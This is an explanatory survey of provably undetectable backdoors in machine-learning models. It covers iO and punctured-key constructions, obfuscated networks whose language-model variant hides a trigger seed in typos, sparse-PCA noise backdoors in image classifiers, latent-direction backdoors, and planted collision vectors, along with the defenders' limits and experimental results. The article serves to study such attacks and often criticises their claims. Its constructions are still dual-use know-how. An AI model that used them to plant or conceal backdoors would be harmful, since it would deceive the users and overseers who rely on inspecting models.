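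To see why, suppose that some efficient test could tell f̃ from f* with advantage a. Imagine someone who has x*, K{x*} and a bit c, and wants to know whether c is the honest output F(K, x*) or the result of a coin toss. They could write c into the program as its answer on x*, obfuscate the program, and run the test on it. If c is the honest output, they have built f̃. If c came from a coin toss, they have built f̃ half the time and f* half the time. The test would therefore separate honest outputs from coin tosses with advantage a/2. No efficient method can do this with more than a negligible advantage, so a must be negligible too. (The argument also needs the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, since the imagined attacker on F has to run it.)

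The defender's total advantage is at most the sum of the contributions along the chain. In the earlier example with 256-bit inputs, the advantage against the punctured output was at most 2⁻⁹¹. Twice that advantage enters the sum, so it contributes at most 2⁻⁹⁰. If the best efficient attack on the obfuscator also has an advantage of 2⁻⁹⁰, the total is at most 2⁻⁸⁹, and the defender wins at most 50% of games plus 2⁻⁹⁰.

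No efficient algorithm can extract K from either program. If one could, it could use K to win the game, which the theorem rules out. The definition of iO doesn't directly guarantee that K stays hidden, because it allows an obfuscator to leave some secrets readable.

The firm could skip the puncturing, which is needed only for the proof. Christiano and colleagues don't mention this, but it follows from the definition of iO. A program that contains the whole of K and flips its own answer on x* behaves exactly like the punctured one, so after padding and obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two the firm started from.

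### The comparison that K allows

A defender with K computes F(K, x) for the current input x and compares it with the output of the program she received. She accepts if the two match and rejects otherwise. She is never wrong, because f always matches and f* differs on the trigger, so her advantage is exactly 1. She needs only black-box access to the obfuscated program.

She can also check a key that someone claims is K by comparing F under that key with the program on 100 random inputs. With a wrong key, the two would typically disagree about half the time, so the key would pass with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The right key passes whether or not the program has a backdoor, since f and f* agree on practically every input. The check is meaningful only if the bank knows in advance which function F the firm uses. Otherwise the firm could present the unobfuscated code of f* as the key.

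In a three-bit version, suppose the honest outputs under K for inputs 000 to 111 are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The bank assigns the accomplice the number 101, whose honest output is 0, so the application should get a check. The firm changes that output to 1.

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
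| Backdoored program f* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs computable with K | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Outputs computable with K{101} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **?** | 0 | 1 |

When the accomplice's application arrives, the program outputs 1. A defender with K computes F(K, 101) = 0, sees the mismatch and sends the application for a check. If the application had been number 100, the program and F would both have given 1, and she would have let it through.

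A defender without K can still run the program on all eight inputs and get the row for f*, but she doesn't know what the row should have been. If the honest row had come from eight coin tosses, the row with a 0 at 101 and the row with a 1 there would be equally likely, and neither would look suspicious.

(This particular honest row does have a pattern. It has a 1 wherever the input contains an odd number of 1s, and an alert defender might notice the exception at 101. No efficient reader can find a pattern in the outputs of a good pseudorandom function. With only three bits, of course, nothing is secure.)

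### Why the punctured key is no help

The punctured key K{101} consists of the seeds s₀, s₁₁ and s₁₀₀ from the tree described earlier. Its holder can confirm seven of the eight outputs. An honest program and a backdoored one differ only on the eighth, so she cannot use these checks to tell them apart.

Suppose the defender receives the key punctured at the current input, whether or not that input is a trigger. With 128-bit inputs, this key gives the correct output for the other 2¹²⁸ − 1 inputs, but it does not help the defender tell whether the current one is a trigger. The proof above still works because the two programs in the iO step behave identically, whatever else the defender knows about them, and the final step already assumes an opponent who has the punctured key. Christiano and colleagues state the theorem only for a defender without the punctured key, but their argument needs no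 new ideas to cover this case.

In the tree construction, the punctured key still reveals which input the firm punctured, because that input's leaf is missing. If a defender could read K{x*} inside the update, she would learn x* before the accomplice's application came up for a decision. She would also have good reason to suspect the firm, because the honest program contains the whole key. The obfuscation therefore has to hide that the program contains a punctured key, and by the theorem it does.

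The trigger alone doesn't help the defender either. She already has it in the game when she receives f*, and it only shows her where to look. To win, she also needs to know what the honest answer there would have been. K supplies that answer, which is exactly what the punctured key leaves out.

### Why unlimited time would be enough

K has n bits, so there are at most 2ⁿ honest functions, far fewer than the number of functions from n bits to one bit. In the three-bit example, the eight keys give at most eight honest rows out of a possible 256.

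A defender with unlimited time can write down the row for every key and accept the program if its row is on the list. She always accepts an honest program, and she wrongly accepts a backdoored one only if the flipped bit turns one key's row into another's.

This is rare for large n. If all 2ⁿ keys give different functions, a standard counting bound shows that on average at most n of the 2ⁿ possible triggers turn one key's function into another's. For n = 3, that could be three triggers in eight, which is poor protection. For n = 128, it is at most 128 in 2¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁷. This defender doesn't need to see the trigger, but even at a billion billion keys per second, testing them all would take her about ten trillion years.

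She also doesn't have to know that the firm used a pseudorandom function, because the voting strategy of the previous section works for any class of small enough VC dimension. Circuits described by a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, that section's failure bound is 15 × 10⁶ × 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻³².

So the code of f* contains enough information to work out what the honest answer on x* would have been. That information is buried, in the sense used earlier, and the firm's protection is the time it takes to extract it.

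The firm could make the information truly missing by replacing F with a table of 2ⁿ real coin tosses, one for each input. This is the coin-tossing attack from the previous section applied to every input, and every defender would have to guess. But for n = 128 the table would need 2¹²⁸ entries, which no bank could store. A pseudorandom function imitates the table with a program of manageable size, but a short key then determines all the answers.

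### With the key but without the trigger

A bank with K can settle the question when the trigger arrives, but it might prefer to know before it installs the update. Suppose it has K and the program's full code but hasn't seen x*.

It can compare F(K, x) with the program's answer on random inputs. Each try finds the altered input with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, even 2⁶⁰ tries (about a billion billion) would find it with a probability of only 2⁻⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Random testing does catch backdoors that alter many more answers. If the firm had altered one answer in a thousand, 5,000 random comparisons would find at least one altered answer 99.3% of the time.

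Even with K, the bank can't gain more than a negligible advantage by any efficient inspection of the code, provided that *injective* one-way functions exist (ones that never give two inputs the same output) and that the firm pads its programs enough. Christiano and colleagues don't address this case, and the conclusion here is a derivation from published results rather than a published theorem.

Boyle and colleagues' search looks like a natural starting point, because the programs inside f and f* differ only on x*. Their result also allows a test to use side information, which here can be K.

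But the plain code of the backdoored program contains x*, so there is no contradiction if the search finds it. The small program that stored k openly had the same problem.

In *Poly-Many Hardcore Bits for Any One-Way Function*, Bellare, Stepanovs and Tessaro ran into the same obstacle while working on a different problem. They wanted to extract many random-looking bits from a secret input x* when everyone can see g(x*) for some one-way function g. Such bits can mask a message. They publish an obfuscated pseudorandom function and use its output on x* as the bits. They had to show that someone who sees g(x*) and the obfuscated program, but not x*, can't tell this output from a random string r.

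Their proof begins much as the backdoor proof does. It punctures the key at x*, writes the honest output into the program as a constant, and then replaces this output with r, both in the program and in what the opponent sees. The opponent now sees a random string, as intended, but the program outputs r on x*, so it is no longer the one that the method publishes. The proof has to restore the original program while leaving the opponent with r, but the code that checks whether x equals x* contains x*, which must stay secret.

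So they changed the check from "is x equal to x*?" to "is g(x) equal to g(x*)?". When g is injective, the two checks always give the same result, so iO hides the replacement. The code before obfuscation now contains g(x*), which is already public, instead of x*. Boyle and colleagues' result then applies, because finding the input on which the altered and original programs differ would require inverting g.

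We can answer the bank's question by changing the check in the same way. Let g be an injective one-way function and let h = g(x*). Let program A compute F(K, x) and flip the answer if g(x) = h.

1. A behaves exactly like the program inside f*, since x* is the only input that g sends to h. So no efficient test can tell an obfuscated A from f*, even with K.
2. A differs from the program inside f only on x*. If some efficient test could tell an obfuscated A from f, Boyle and colleagues' search would find x* from the plain code of the two programs. That code contains K, g and h, but not x*, so the search would have inverted g.

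So an efficient defender who has K but not the trigger can't tell f* from f. The firm doesn't have to put g into its own program. Program A, like f̃, exists only in the proof, but the firm must pad f and f* to at least A's size for the proof to apply. The argument also works only if x* is hard to guess. If the bank used consecutive reference numbers instead of random ones, a defender with K could test the numbers it was about to assign.

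A one-way function can hide the trigger x* only until it arrives. The defender then has x* and can expose the backdoor by making a single comparison with F(K, x*).

This derivation doesn't require F to be pseudorandom and works for any program whose original source code the bank has. The firm could take an ordinary program, flip its answer on one random input and obfuscate it, and the bank couldn't tell the result from an obfuscated copy of the original, even with the original source. A change in the file since the last release wouldn't reveal the flip, because obfuscating an unchanged program again also produces a different file.

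The proof needs only indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and a one-way function to hide where the altered answer is. The pseudorandom function keeps a defender who sees that answer from recognizing that it is wrong.

Bellare and Stepanovs, in *Point-Function Obfuscation*, prove a closely related result about the small program that answers "yes" only on k and stores g(k) to check for it. Obfuscation hides k even from an opponent with side information, as long as g remains hard to invert given that information. In the bank's case, the side information is K, which reveals nothing about x* because the firm drew K independently of it.

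### More than one trigger

A firm with a thousand accomplices can puncture K at a thousand reference numbers and hard-code a flipped bit for each. The proof for the run-time game extends to this case by handling one trigger at a time, and Boyle and colleagues' search still works as long as the programs differ on only polynomially many inputs.

The search fails when the number of altered inputs is exponential. Suppose the programs differ on d inputs. As the proof changes the answers one by one, a test's probability of flagging the program might rise by only about 1/d with each change. If d grows faster than any polynomial, a rise of about 1/d is too small for an efficient search to measure.

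A *differing-inputs obfuscator* gives the same guarantee for programs that differ on any number of inputs. Bellare and colleagues point to evidence that its strongest form, which allows arbitrary side information, may not exist. This is a problem for backdoors with exponentially many triggers, such as the 2022 signature check, but the 2024 attack avoids it by altering very little.

### Which programs and which attackers

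The theorem shows that the class of all polynomial-size circuits includes some that no efficient defender can protect. Others may be defensible, so a defence that works well on ordinary classifiers wouldn't contradict the theorem. The bank's main loan classifier, unlike the program that selects applications for checking, gives mostly predictable answers. If it approves an applicant with no income and large debts, a defender can look at similar applications to guess what it would have answered without a backdoor.

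Even for the selection program, the game is slightly kinder to the attacker than real life would be. It requires f* to change the answer on x*, whichever way that goes. The accomplice only benefits when 0 becomes 1. If the firm attacks only in those cases, every trigger is among the applications that the program lets through, and a bank that rechecked all of those would catch it. It would then be checking every application by hand, though, and would have no use for the program. Among the applications that the program lets through, the bank still can't tell which are triggers. (If it could, it could use the same method to win the original game, where about half of the triggers are of this kind.)

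The attacker must also be able to write the program. The theorem doesn't apply to attackers who can only supply labels for training examples, like those in Kaneko's work.

Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks compute their answers. An attacker who can edit a network's weights directly doesn't have to rely on training to obfuscate it.

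## Backdoors in obfuscated and in pre-trained neural networks, 2024 to 2026

With the 2022 signature check, every loan application has a similar version that triggers the backdoor, but anyone who reads the weights can see the check. Goldwasser and colleagues considered hiding it with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but wrote that iO's guarantees "are not strong enough to yield white-box undetectability". The classifiers with and without the check disagree on exponentially many inputs, too many for iO's known guarantees to cover.

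### A check that may have no solution

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding a second condition to the check. A single stored string determines whether anything can satisfy that condition.

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. Write an application as (w, u, σ), where w is its main part, u has room for a seed and σ has room for a signature. The backdoored classifier stores a string r and a verification key, and computes

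h̃(w, u, σ) = "approve" if G(u) = r and σ is a valid signature of w, and h(w) otherwise.

The firm picks a random seed s and stores r = G(s). Its key consists of s and the signing key. To activate an application, the firm writes s and a signature of w into the last two parts.

A generator that stretches two bits to four shows what the stored string does:

| Seed u | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
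| G(u) | 0110 | 1011 | 0001 | 1100 |

If r is 1011, the seed 01 satisfies the condition and the backdoor works. If r is 0111, no seed does, so the classifier gives the same answers as h whatever signatures people submit. Twelve of the sixteen possible strings disable the backdoor this way. With 128-bit seeds, almost no 256-bit string has a matching seed. Waters and Sahai's encryption scheme also uses this fact.

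The proof of undetectability takes two steps.

1. Replace r = G(s) with a truly random string. No efficient reader can notice, because G is a pseudorandom generator and s appears nowhere else in the program.
2. The random string almost certainly has no seed, so the program now behaves exactly like h. If the firm has padded h to the same size, iO hides which of the two it obfuscated.

An obfuscated backdoored classifier is therefore indistinguishable from an obfuscated h. The version with the dead check exists only in the proof, and the honest classifier contains no check at all. (The published proof compares G(u) with G(r) at this point, but the argument needs r itself.)

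The one stored string switches all the triggers on or off together, so the proof doesn't need Boyle and colleagues' search, which would fail with this many triggers.

Kalavasis and colleagues explain why the firm can't base the backdoor on just any hard problem. The firm could store a complicated logical formula and let anyone who finds values that make it true open the backdoor. Deciding whether such values exist is hard in the worst case, but the particular formulas the firm generates may still be easy. A pseudorandom generator's security is defined for randomly chosen seeds, as the proof requires.

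### What the seed and the signing key allow

Someone with the whole key can test a classifier for the backdoor before using it. She takes an application that the classifier refuses, writes in s and a signature, and runs it again. The classifier now approves the application if it is backdoored, and otherwise almost always still refuses it, because the altered digits barely affect its output. She needs only black-box access and, unlike the bank that held K in the previous section, doesn't have to wait for an attack.

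The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, as in the 2022 construction, because a leaked trigger reveals s but a new application needs a new signature. However, every trigger contains the same s, so a bank that knows one trigger can recognise all later ones at run time. Even without knowing that any application was a trigger, it might notice the same 128 bits in two customers' files. Kalavasis and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from their construction.

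### The price of obfuscation

The theorem applies only if honest training also ends with obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the honest obfuscated pipeline. A firm trains a network, converts it to a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit with iO and converts the result back to a network. The backdooring firm does the same, but inserts the check before obfuscating.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have reasons to obfuscate, since a network's weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. This is plausible, but a bank can refuse to accept obfuscated networks, and then the theorem doesn't protect a firm that plants a backdoor. Honest firms would also have to pad their circuits enough to leave room for a backdoor, which they otherwise have no reason to do. Nobody can yet run iO on a network of useful size.

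The trigger also needs space in the input. The construction scales each attribute to a number between 0 and 1, keeps the leading bits, and writes the seed and signature into the later ones. Suppose an application has 20 attributes and the firm keeps the first 10 bits of each. An amount on a scale up to $100,000 then changes by less than $100. A 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature take up 640 bits, or 32 more bits per attribute. If all 20 attributes were amounts in whole cents, they would have room for only about 265 bits. An image has far more room. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that adding noise to the input would destroy the trigger, but that a modified attack could survive the noise.

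A language model reads text, which has no low-order bits, so Kalavasis and colleagues assume a *steganographic function*, a method of hiding a message in a prompt so that the model can recover it. Their example is a dictionary of common typos in which the correct spelling of a word stands for 0 and the typo for 1. The network contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the malicious one answers whenever the hidden message is the right seed. Encoding a random 128-bit seed this way would take about 64 typos, so a practical attack would need a subtler method. They leave out the signature because they found no clear way to divide a text into a part to sign and a part to hold the signature, so a single leaked prompt containing the seed reveals the whole key.

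### Noise in place of obfuscation

Many people download models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which Choudhary and colleagues published in May 2026, concerns ordinary image classifiers of this kind, and its backdoor needs no obfuscation.

Such a classifier first turns an image into a list of d numbers, its features. In the simplest case, a final layer then scores each class using a column of d weights. Choudhary and colleagues compare two ways of altering a column w:

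- clean reference: w + η
- backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, s is a secret direction with only k nonzero coordinates, and ξ is a random number with variance σ², drawn anew for each column. Adding a fixed pattern to any image pushes its features along s and so towards the attacker's chosen class. The key consists of s and this pattern.

If we subtract w and divide by τ, the clean columns have variance 1 in every direction, while the backdoored ones have variance 1 + θ along s, where θ = σ²/τ². Telling the two apart is the sparse PCA problem, on which Goldwasser and colleagues had based their backdoor for ReLU networks. The proof turns any detector into a solver for that problem. The solver takes a batch of vectors that may contain a hidden spike, scales them by τ, adds them to the weights of a real classifier and runs the detector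 on the result.

The guarantee is weaker than those from iO or lattices, because every efficient test's advantage tends to 0 as the layers get wider, but perhaps very slowly. An advantage of 1/log₂ d, which is 0.11 for d = 512, would satisfy it. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted-clique conjecture behind sparse PCA gives no better rate, and that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible advantage.

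They tested three architectures on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). They ran each of the nine combinations with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of triggered images that the networks assigned to the attacker's class, followed by the loss of accuracy on ordinary images in percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
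|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5%, 6.1 | 75.5%, 5.9 | 75.0%, 7.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5%, 8.5 | 80.4%, 9.1 | 60.8%, 7.0 |
| Vision transformer | 99.6%, 0.2 | 95.5%, 1.4 | 70.8%, 0.4 |

On clean models, the same patterns succeeded 0.3% to 29% of the time. Someone who has the pattern can therefore usually recognise a backdoored model by testing the pattern on a few dozen images. Retraining the final layers on a little clean data removed the backdoor in some cases (success fell to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN) but had little effect in others.

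Three published detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger did badly without the key, with an average advantage of 0.12. Even a useless detector would score above 0, because Choudhary and colleagues took the absolute value of the gap in each combination. Out of 90 backdoored and 90 clean models in total, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored models and 31 clean ones, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it had some ability to tell them apart.

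### When measuring accuracy is enough

On ResNet-18 models trained on SVHN, a test of accuracy alone would have beaten all three detectors. The ten noised reference models, which had no backdoor, averaged 94.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the ten backdoored models averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2. Cantelli's inequality implies that a cut-off at 93.3% would have separated at least eight of the backdoored models from all ten reference models, an advantage of at least 0.8. UNICORN, the best of the three detectors on this combination, had an advantage of 0.5.

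Someone who downloads a model may not know that it should score 94%, and the uploader can advertise 85%. But the theorem is meant to cover defenders who know the original classifier, so it can't apply to these models.

The attack works and the theorem may well be right, but the experiments don't show an attack that the theorem protects, because θ is too large. Sparse PCA is thought to be hard when θ is well below k√(log d/m), where m is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and m = 10, that expression is about 17, while θ in the experiments ranged from about 9,200 to 25,600. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the theorem's condition because their ratio of θ to k doesn't grow with d. But the condition describes what happens as d tends to infinity, so it doesn't guarantee hardness for a network with 512 features.

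### Which model counts as clean

The theorem also depends on treating the noised classifier as the clean one. Choudhary and colleagues couldn't use honest training as the standard, as Goldwasser and colleagues had, because nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. They argue that a classifier's behaviour determines whether it is backdoored, so if the noise is too weak to change any prediction, the noised classifier is as harmless as the original and a sound detector has to accept it.

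The noise was weak. The noised and original classifiers agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, and the trigger patterns worked on both at about the same low rate.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noised weights would not occur naturally. If a repository had a test that recognised added noise, the test would flag the backdoored classifier and the noised reference equally often, so its advantage in Choudhary and colleagues' game would be 0. Yet it would catch every backdoored upload, and it would raise false alarms only on harmless models to which someone had added noise. If nobody uploaded such models, there would be no false alarms.

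Choudhary and colleagues answer that the reference only has to be harmless and needn't resemble what people publish. They are right if the aim is a detector that never rejects a harmless model. But a repository that screens real uploads can accept a detector that sometimes does, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a detector.

A defender who has the original weights can see at once that someone has changed the file, but she still has to decide whether the change is plain noise or noise with a secret direction in it. In the range where sparse PCA is hard, the original weights don't help her decide, because the proof already assumes that she knows them.

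At the settings in the experiments, they would help a great deal. For ResNet-18, the noise moves each column by a distance of about 23τ in a random direction, while the secret part typically moves it by 96τ or more along s. The ten changes would mostly lie close to a single line. Ten changes made of noise alone would be nearly at right angles to one another. The defender could thus detect the backdoor and read off s, which is half of the key. (Choudhary and colleagues recover s in a similar way for their own measurements, by subtracting the weights of a noised reference from those of the backdoored model.)

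### Directions that the network already has

Eggen and colleagues, also writing in May 2026, build their backdoor from a direction the network already has instead of adding a new one. A network that can tell ships from trucks must have a direction in its features that leads from one to the other. The backdoor strengthens the network's response along such a direction, so that adding a pattern to an image of a ship makes the network classify it as a truck. The key consists of the strengthened direction and the pattern. The backdoored network has the same architecture as the clean model and differs only in the weights of its output layer.

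Eggen and colleagues prove only that, if the layer's weights were independent Gaussian numbers, the altered weights would have exactly the spiked distribution of the sparse PCA problem. The weights of a trained network aren't independent, and the direction isn't random, so the hardness of sparse PCA doesn't carry over. The researchers acknowledge this and state undetectability as a conjecture.

Their conjecture even allows the defender to know the direction and strength of the change. In the idealised Gaussian case, this knowledge would normally be enough to detect the change, since she could measure the variance of the weights along that direction. A defender who doesn't know the direction can search for it, because ten classes give only 45 pairs to try. Her estimates would be rough, because such directions vary with the training run and the images used to find them.

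The backdoor's only possible protection is that trained networks vary a lot along these directions even without one. A large variance may mean only that the network has learned to separate ships from trucks. To tell whether the variance is too large, the defender would need to know what is normal, but Eggen and colleagues assume that she has no clean model and can't train one. This assumption fits a small customer of a large provider. A defender who could train a few dozen comparable networks might do much better, and no hardness result rules this out.

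The measurements cover a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). Across the 16 combinations of model and class pair, the models assigned between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the target class. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3 percentage points for the transformer and at most 9 for the ResNet.

The backdoor's contribution to these results varies greatly. On the transformer, one pattern made the model classify basophils as eosinophils (both are types of white blood cell) 89% of the time with the backdoor and never without it. Another made it classify fat tissue as background 100% of the time with the backdoor and 96% without it. In nine of the 16 cases, the pattern made the clean model misclassify images more than half the time. Such a pattern is mostly an ordinary adversarial example, which the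 attacker could have used without changing the weights.

The strength of the change also matters. For the ResNet on blood cells, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the success rate from 24% to 97% without reducing accuracy, while a strength of 1 reduced accuracy from 98% to 81%. Eggen and colleagues have no rule for how small the strength must be for the conjecture to hold.

They also tried standard defences, most of which were allowed to reduce accuracy by at most 5%. Neural Cleanse didn't reliably identify the target class in any of the 16 cases. Pruning, clipping the weights and adding noise to them usually left the backdoor's success rate high. The lowest success rate was 35%, after clipping. The pattern in that case had already fooled the clean model 27% of the time, so clipping had removed most of the backdoor's added effect. None of these defences measures the variance along the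 directions between classes, which is the test the conjecture is about.

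## Backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace, 2026

A defender with unlimited time could find the key of the 2022 Fourier backdoor and prove that the firm had tampered with the weights. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that even this defender can hardly detect, because honestly built networks contain keys of the same kind. The firm knows one such key, and nobody else can efficiently find any.

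### Inputs that collide

The 2022 backdoors turn a refusal into an approval by changing the application slightly. This backdoor instead leaves the output almost unchanged when the input changes in a way that should move it. Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs *δ-colliding* if the network's outputs for them are within δ of each other. The firm's key is a vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. For every input x, the inputs x and x + z collide, and so do x and x + 40z, though with a δ 40 times as large.

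Suppose the bank uses a network to turn each scanned document into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and treats two documents as the same if their lists are close. Someone with z could cover a page in heavy noise, and the bank's system would still match it to the original.

The network has to meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries are independent draws from the standard bell curve, and training never changes them.
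- The remaining layers together are *bi-Lipschitz*, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by limited factors.
- Inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition describes a common way to shrink data. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that a random matrix of this kind roughly preserves the distances between data points chosen before the matrix is drawn.

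The other two conditions stop outsiders from finding collisions easily. Since A has fewer rows than columns, simple linear algebra produces vectors that A sends exactly to zero. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* that anyone could shrink such a vector to fit a limited range, or enlarge it until its entries were practically whole numbers. Requiring the entries to be both small and whole blocks both tricks.

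The bi-Lipschitz condition rules out the bank's loan classifier. When a network outputs only yes or no, collisions are worthless, because anyone can find two different applications that the bank approves. The condition also rules out ordinary ReLU units, but it allows *leaky* ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with 0.

### Planting the vector

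The firm chooses z by tossing n coins before it draws any weights. For each row of A, it then draws an ordinary Gaussian vector g and corrects it:

a = g + ((b − ⟨g, z⟩) / n) · z.

Since ⟨z, z⟩ = n, the corrected row satisfies ⟨a, z⟩ = b. The firm draws b from the bell curve that ⟨g, z⟩ would follow, cut off at ±κ√n for a tiny κ.

Take n = 4, z = (1, −1, −1, 1), g = (0.9, 0.2, −0.5, 0.4) and b = 0. Then ⟨g, z⟩ = 1.6, so the firm subtracts 0.4 · z and gets a = (0.5, 0.6, −0.1, 0), which gives ⟨a, z⟩ = 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.

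In larger networks, the correction to each weight is much smaller. With n = 10,000, ⟨g, z⟩ is typically around 100, so each weight changes by about 0.01, while the weights vary by about 1.

Once every row has its correction, each entry of Az has absolute value at most κ√n. Therefore A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for x + z as for x.

(The firm could also draw whole rows until one happened to meet the limit. With κ = 2⁻⁹⁹, it would need about 2⁹⁹ attempts per row.)

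### Why an honest matrix looks almost the same

Every row of the planted matrix is nearly at right angles to z, which sounds like a clear trace. But an honest matrix also has ±1 vectors that are nearly at right angles to all its rows. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and each meets the limit in all m rows with probability about (0.8κ)ᵐ, so the average number is

2ⁿ · (0.8κ)ᵐ.

For 10,000 inputs, 100 rows and κ = 2⁻⁹⁹, that is about 2 × 10²⁰.

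Let N(A) be the number of such vectors for a matrix A. The firm's procedure could have produced A from any of them, so it is 10% more likely than honest sampling to produce a matrix that has 10% more of these vectors than average. This is the only difference between the two procedures, and it would disappear if N(A) were the same for every matrix.

The *total variation distance* between two ways of producing something is the largest advantage that any test can have in telling them apart, however long it runs. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart, because the best test on a single toss flags heads. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the distance between honest and planted matrices by

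√( ½ · ln( E[N²] / E[N]² ) ),

where E is the average over honest matrices. If N never varied, the ratio would be 1 and the bound 0. They prove that the distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, when m is large and n is much larger.

With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, √(m/n) is 0.1. At these sizes, N typically varies by about 7% according to the paper's exact formula for the ratio, so the distance is about 0.03.

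In standard cryptographic schemes, which compute with whole numbers modulo some q, symmetry keeps the number of solutions constant or nearly constant. Real-number arithmetic lacks this symmetry, because similar vectors give similar outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues found that pairs of vectors almost at right angles to each other cause most of the variation in N. Each such pair is only weakly correlated, but they vastly outnumber pairs of similar vectors.

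The bound covers the finished network as well as its first layer, because the firm trains the later layers exactly as an honest firm would, and applying the same procedure to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. The backdoor also can't reduce accuracy much. At this distance, if honestly trained networks are right 99% of the time, backdoored ones are right at least 96% of the time.

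### The trace that remains

A defender can come close to the best possible advantage by adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. For an honest matrix of this size, the total averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The firm's correction removes nearly all of each row's variation along z, which lowers the average by 1 per row, to 999,900. A defender who flags totals below 999,950 has an advantage of about 0.03, so on an even mix of honest and backdoored networks she is right about 51.4% of the time.

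The bound in this guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one, since √(m/n) is not negligible and the test is fast. A customer who bought about 2,200 networks from the firm, each with a freshly drawn first layer, could tell with 95% confidence whether the firm plants vectors in them, but the bank has only one network. The guarantee is still stronger than a cryptographic one in that it holds against tests of any running time and needs no unproved assumption.

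### How much the key is worth

An undetectable key is useless if outsiders can do as well without it, as they can with the Fourier backdoor. For collisions, Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as

(the smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (the largest output distance the key gives).

For a network with d layers and leaky ReLU units of slope α, they guarantee a strength of at least the order of

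αᵈ · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(½+ε) · γ^(d−1)).

Here ε can be any positive constant, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions.

In the example, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Dividing by √n and √m removes a factor of 1,000. With the usual slope of 0.01, each layer can reduce the guaranteed strength by another factor of 100, so ten layers would leave about 10⁷, even if the later layers stretched every direction equally. With fourteen layers, the formula no longer guarantees a strength above 1. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), a set of slides for an MIT lecture, lists "no hard depth constraint" among the construction's features. That is right when n can grow with the depth, but at a fixed size every extra layer lowers the guaranteed strength.

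Computer arithmetic sets another limit. A cancellation as fine as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ requires weights with more than 100 binary digits, and ordinary double-precision numbers have 53.

The strength comes from a large gap between the vectors that exist and those anyone knows how to find. In the example, a random ±1 vector x gives an output Ax of length about 1,000. The 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues analyses a method that goes through the columns of A one at a time and chooses each sign to keep the running total short. This method reaches a length of about 63. The firm's z gives a length below 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

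The same paper uses CLWE, the problem behind the Fourier backdoor, to show why much better methods are unlikely. In CLWE, each Gaussian vector aⱼ comes with a number, and the task is to tell whether these numbers are close to ⟨aⱼ, s⟩ modulo 1, for a secret s, or random. Suppose someone can find a nonzero vector x of small whole numbers for which Ax is close to zero, where A is the matrix with columns aⱼ. She multiplies each sample's number by the matching entry of x and adds the results modulo 1. The total is close to ⟨Ax, s⟩, and therefore to 0, if the numbers came from s, and random otherwise. An efficient way of finding x would therefore solve CLWE, which is hard if certain lattice problems are. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, had already derived a closely related result directly from lattice problems.

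An advance in lattice algorithms could therefore expose the Fourier backdoor. The planted-vector backdoor would remain as hard to detect, but it would lose its value because anyone could find vectors like the planted one.

### Possession as evidence

With the earlier white-box backdoors, a defender who somehow extracted the key from the model would have proved that someone had planted a backdoor. Here she would learn almost nothing from finding the key, because an honestly generated matrix of the same size has about 10²⁰ vectors like it. Dual EC was similar, because every pair of points P and Q has a matching d, whether or not anyone knows it.

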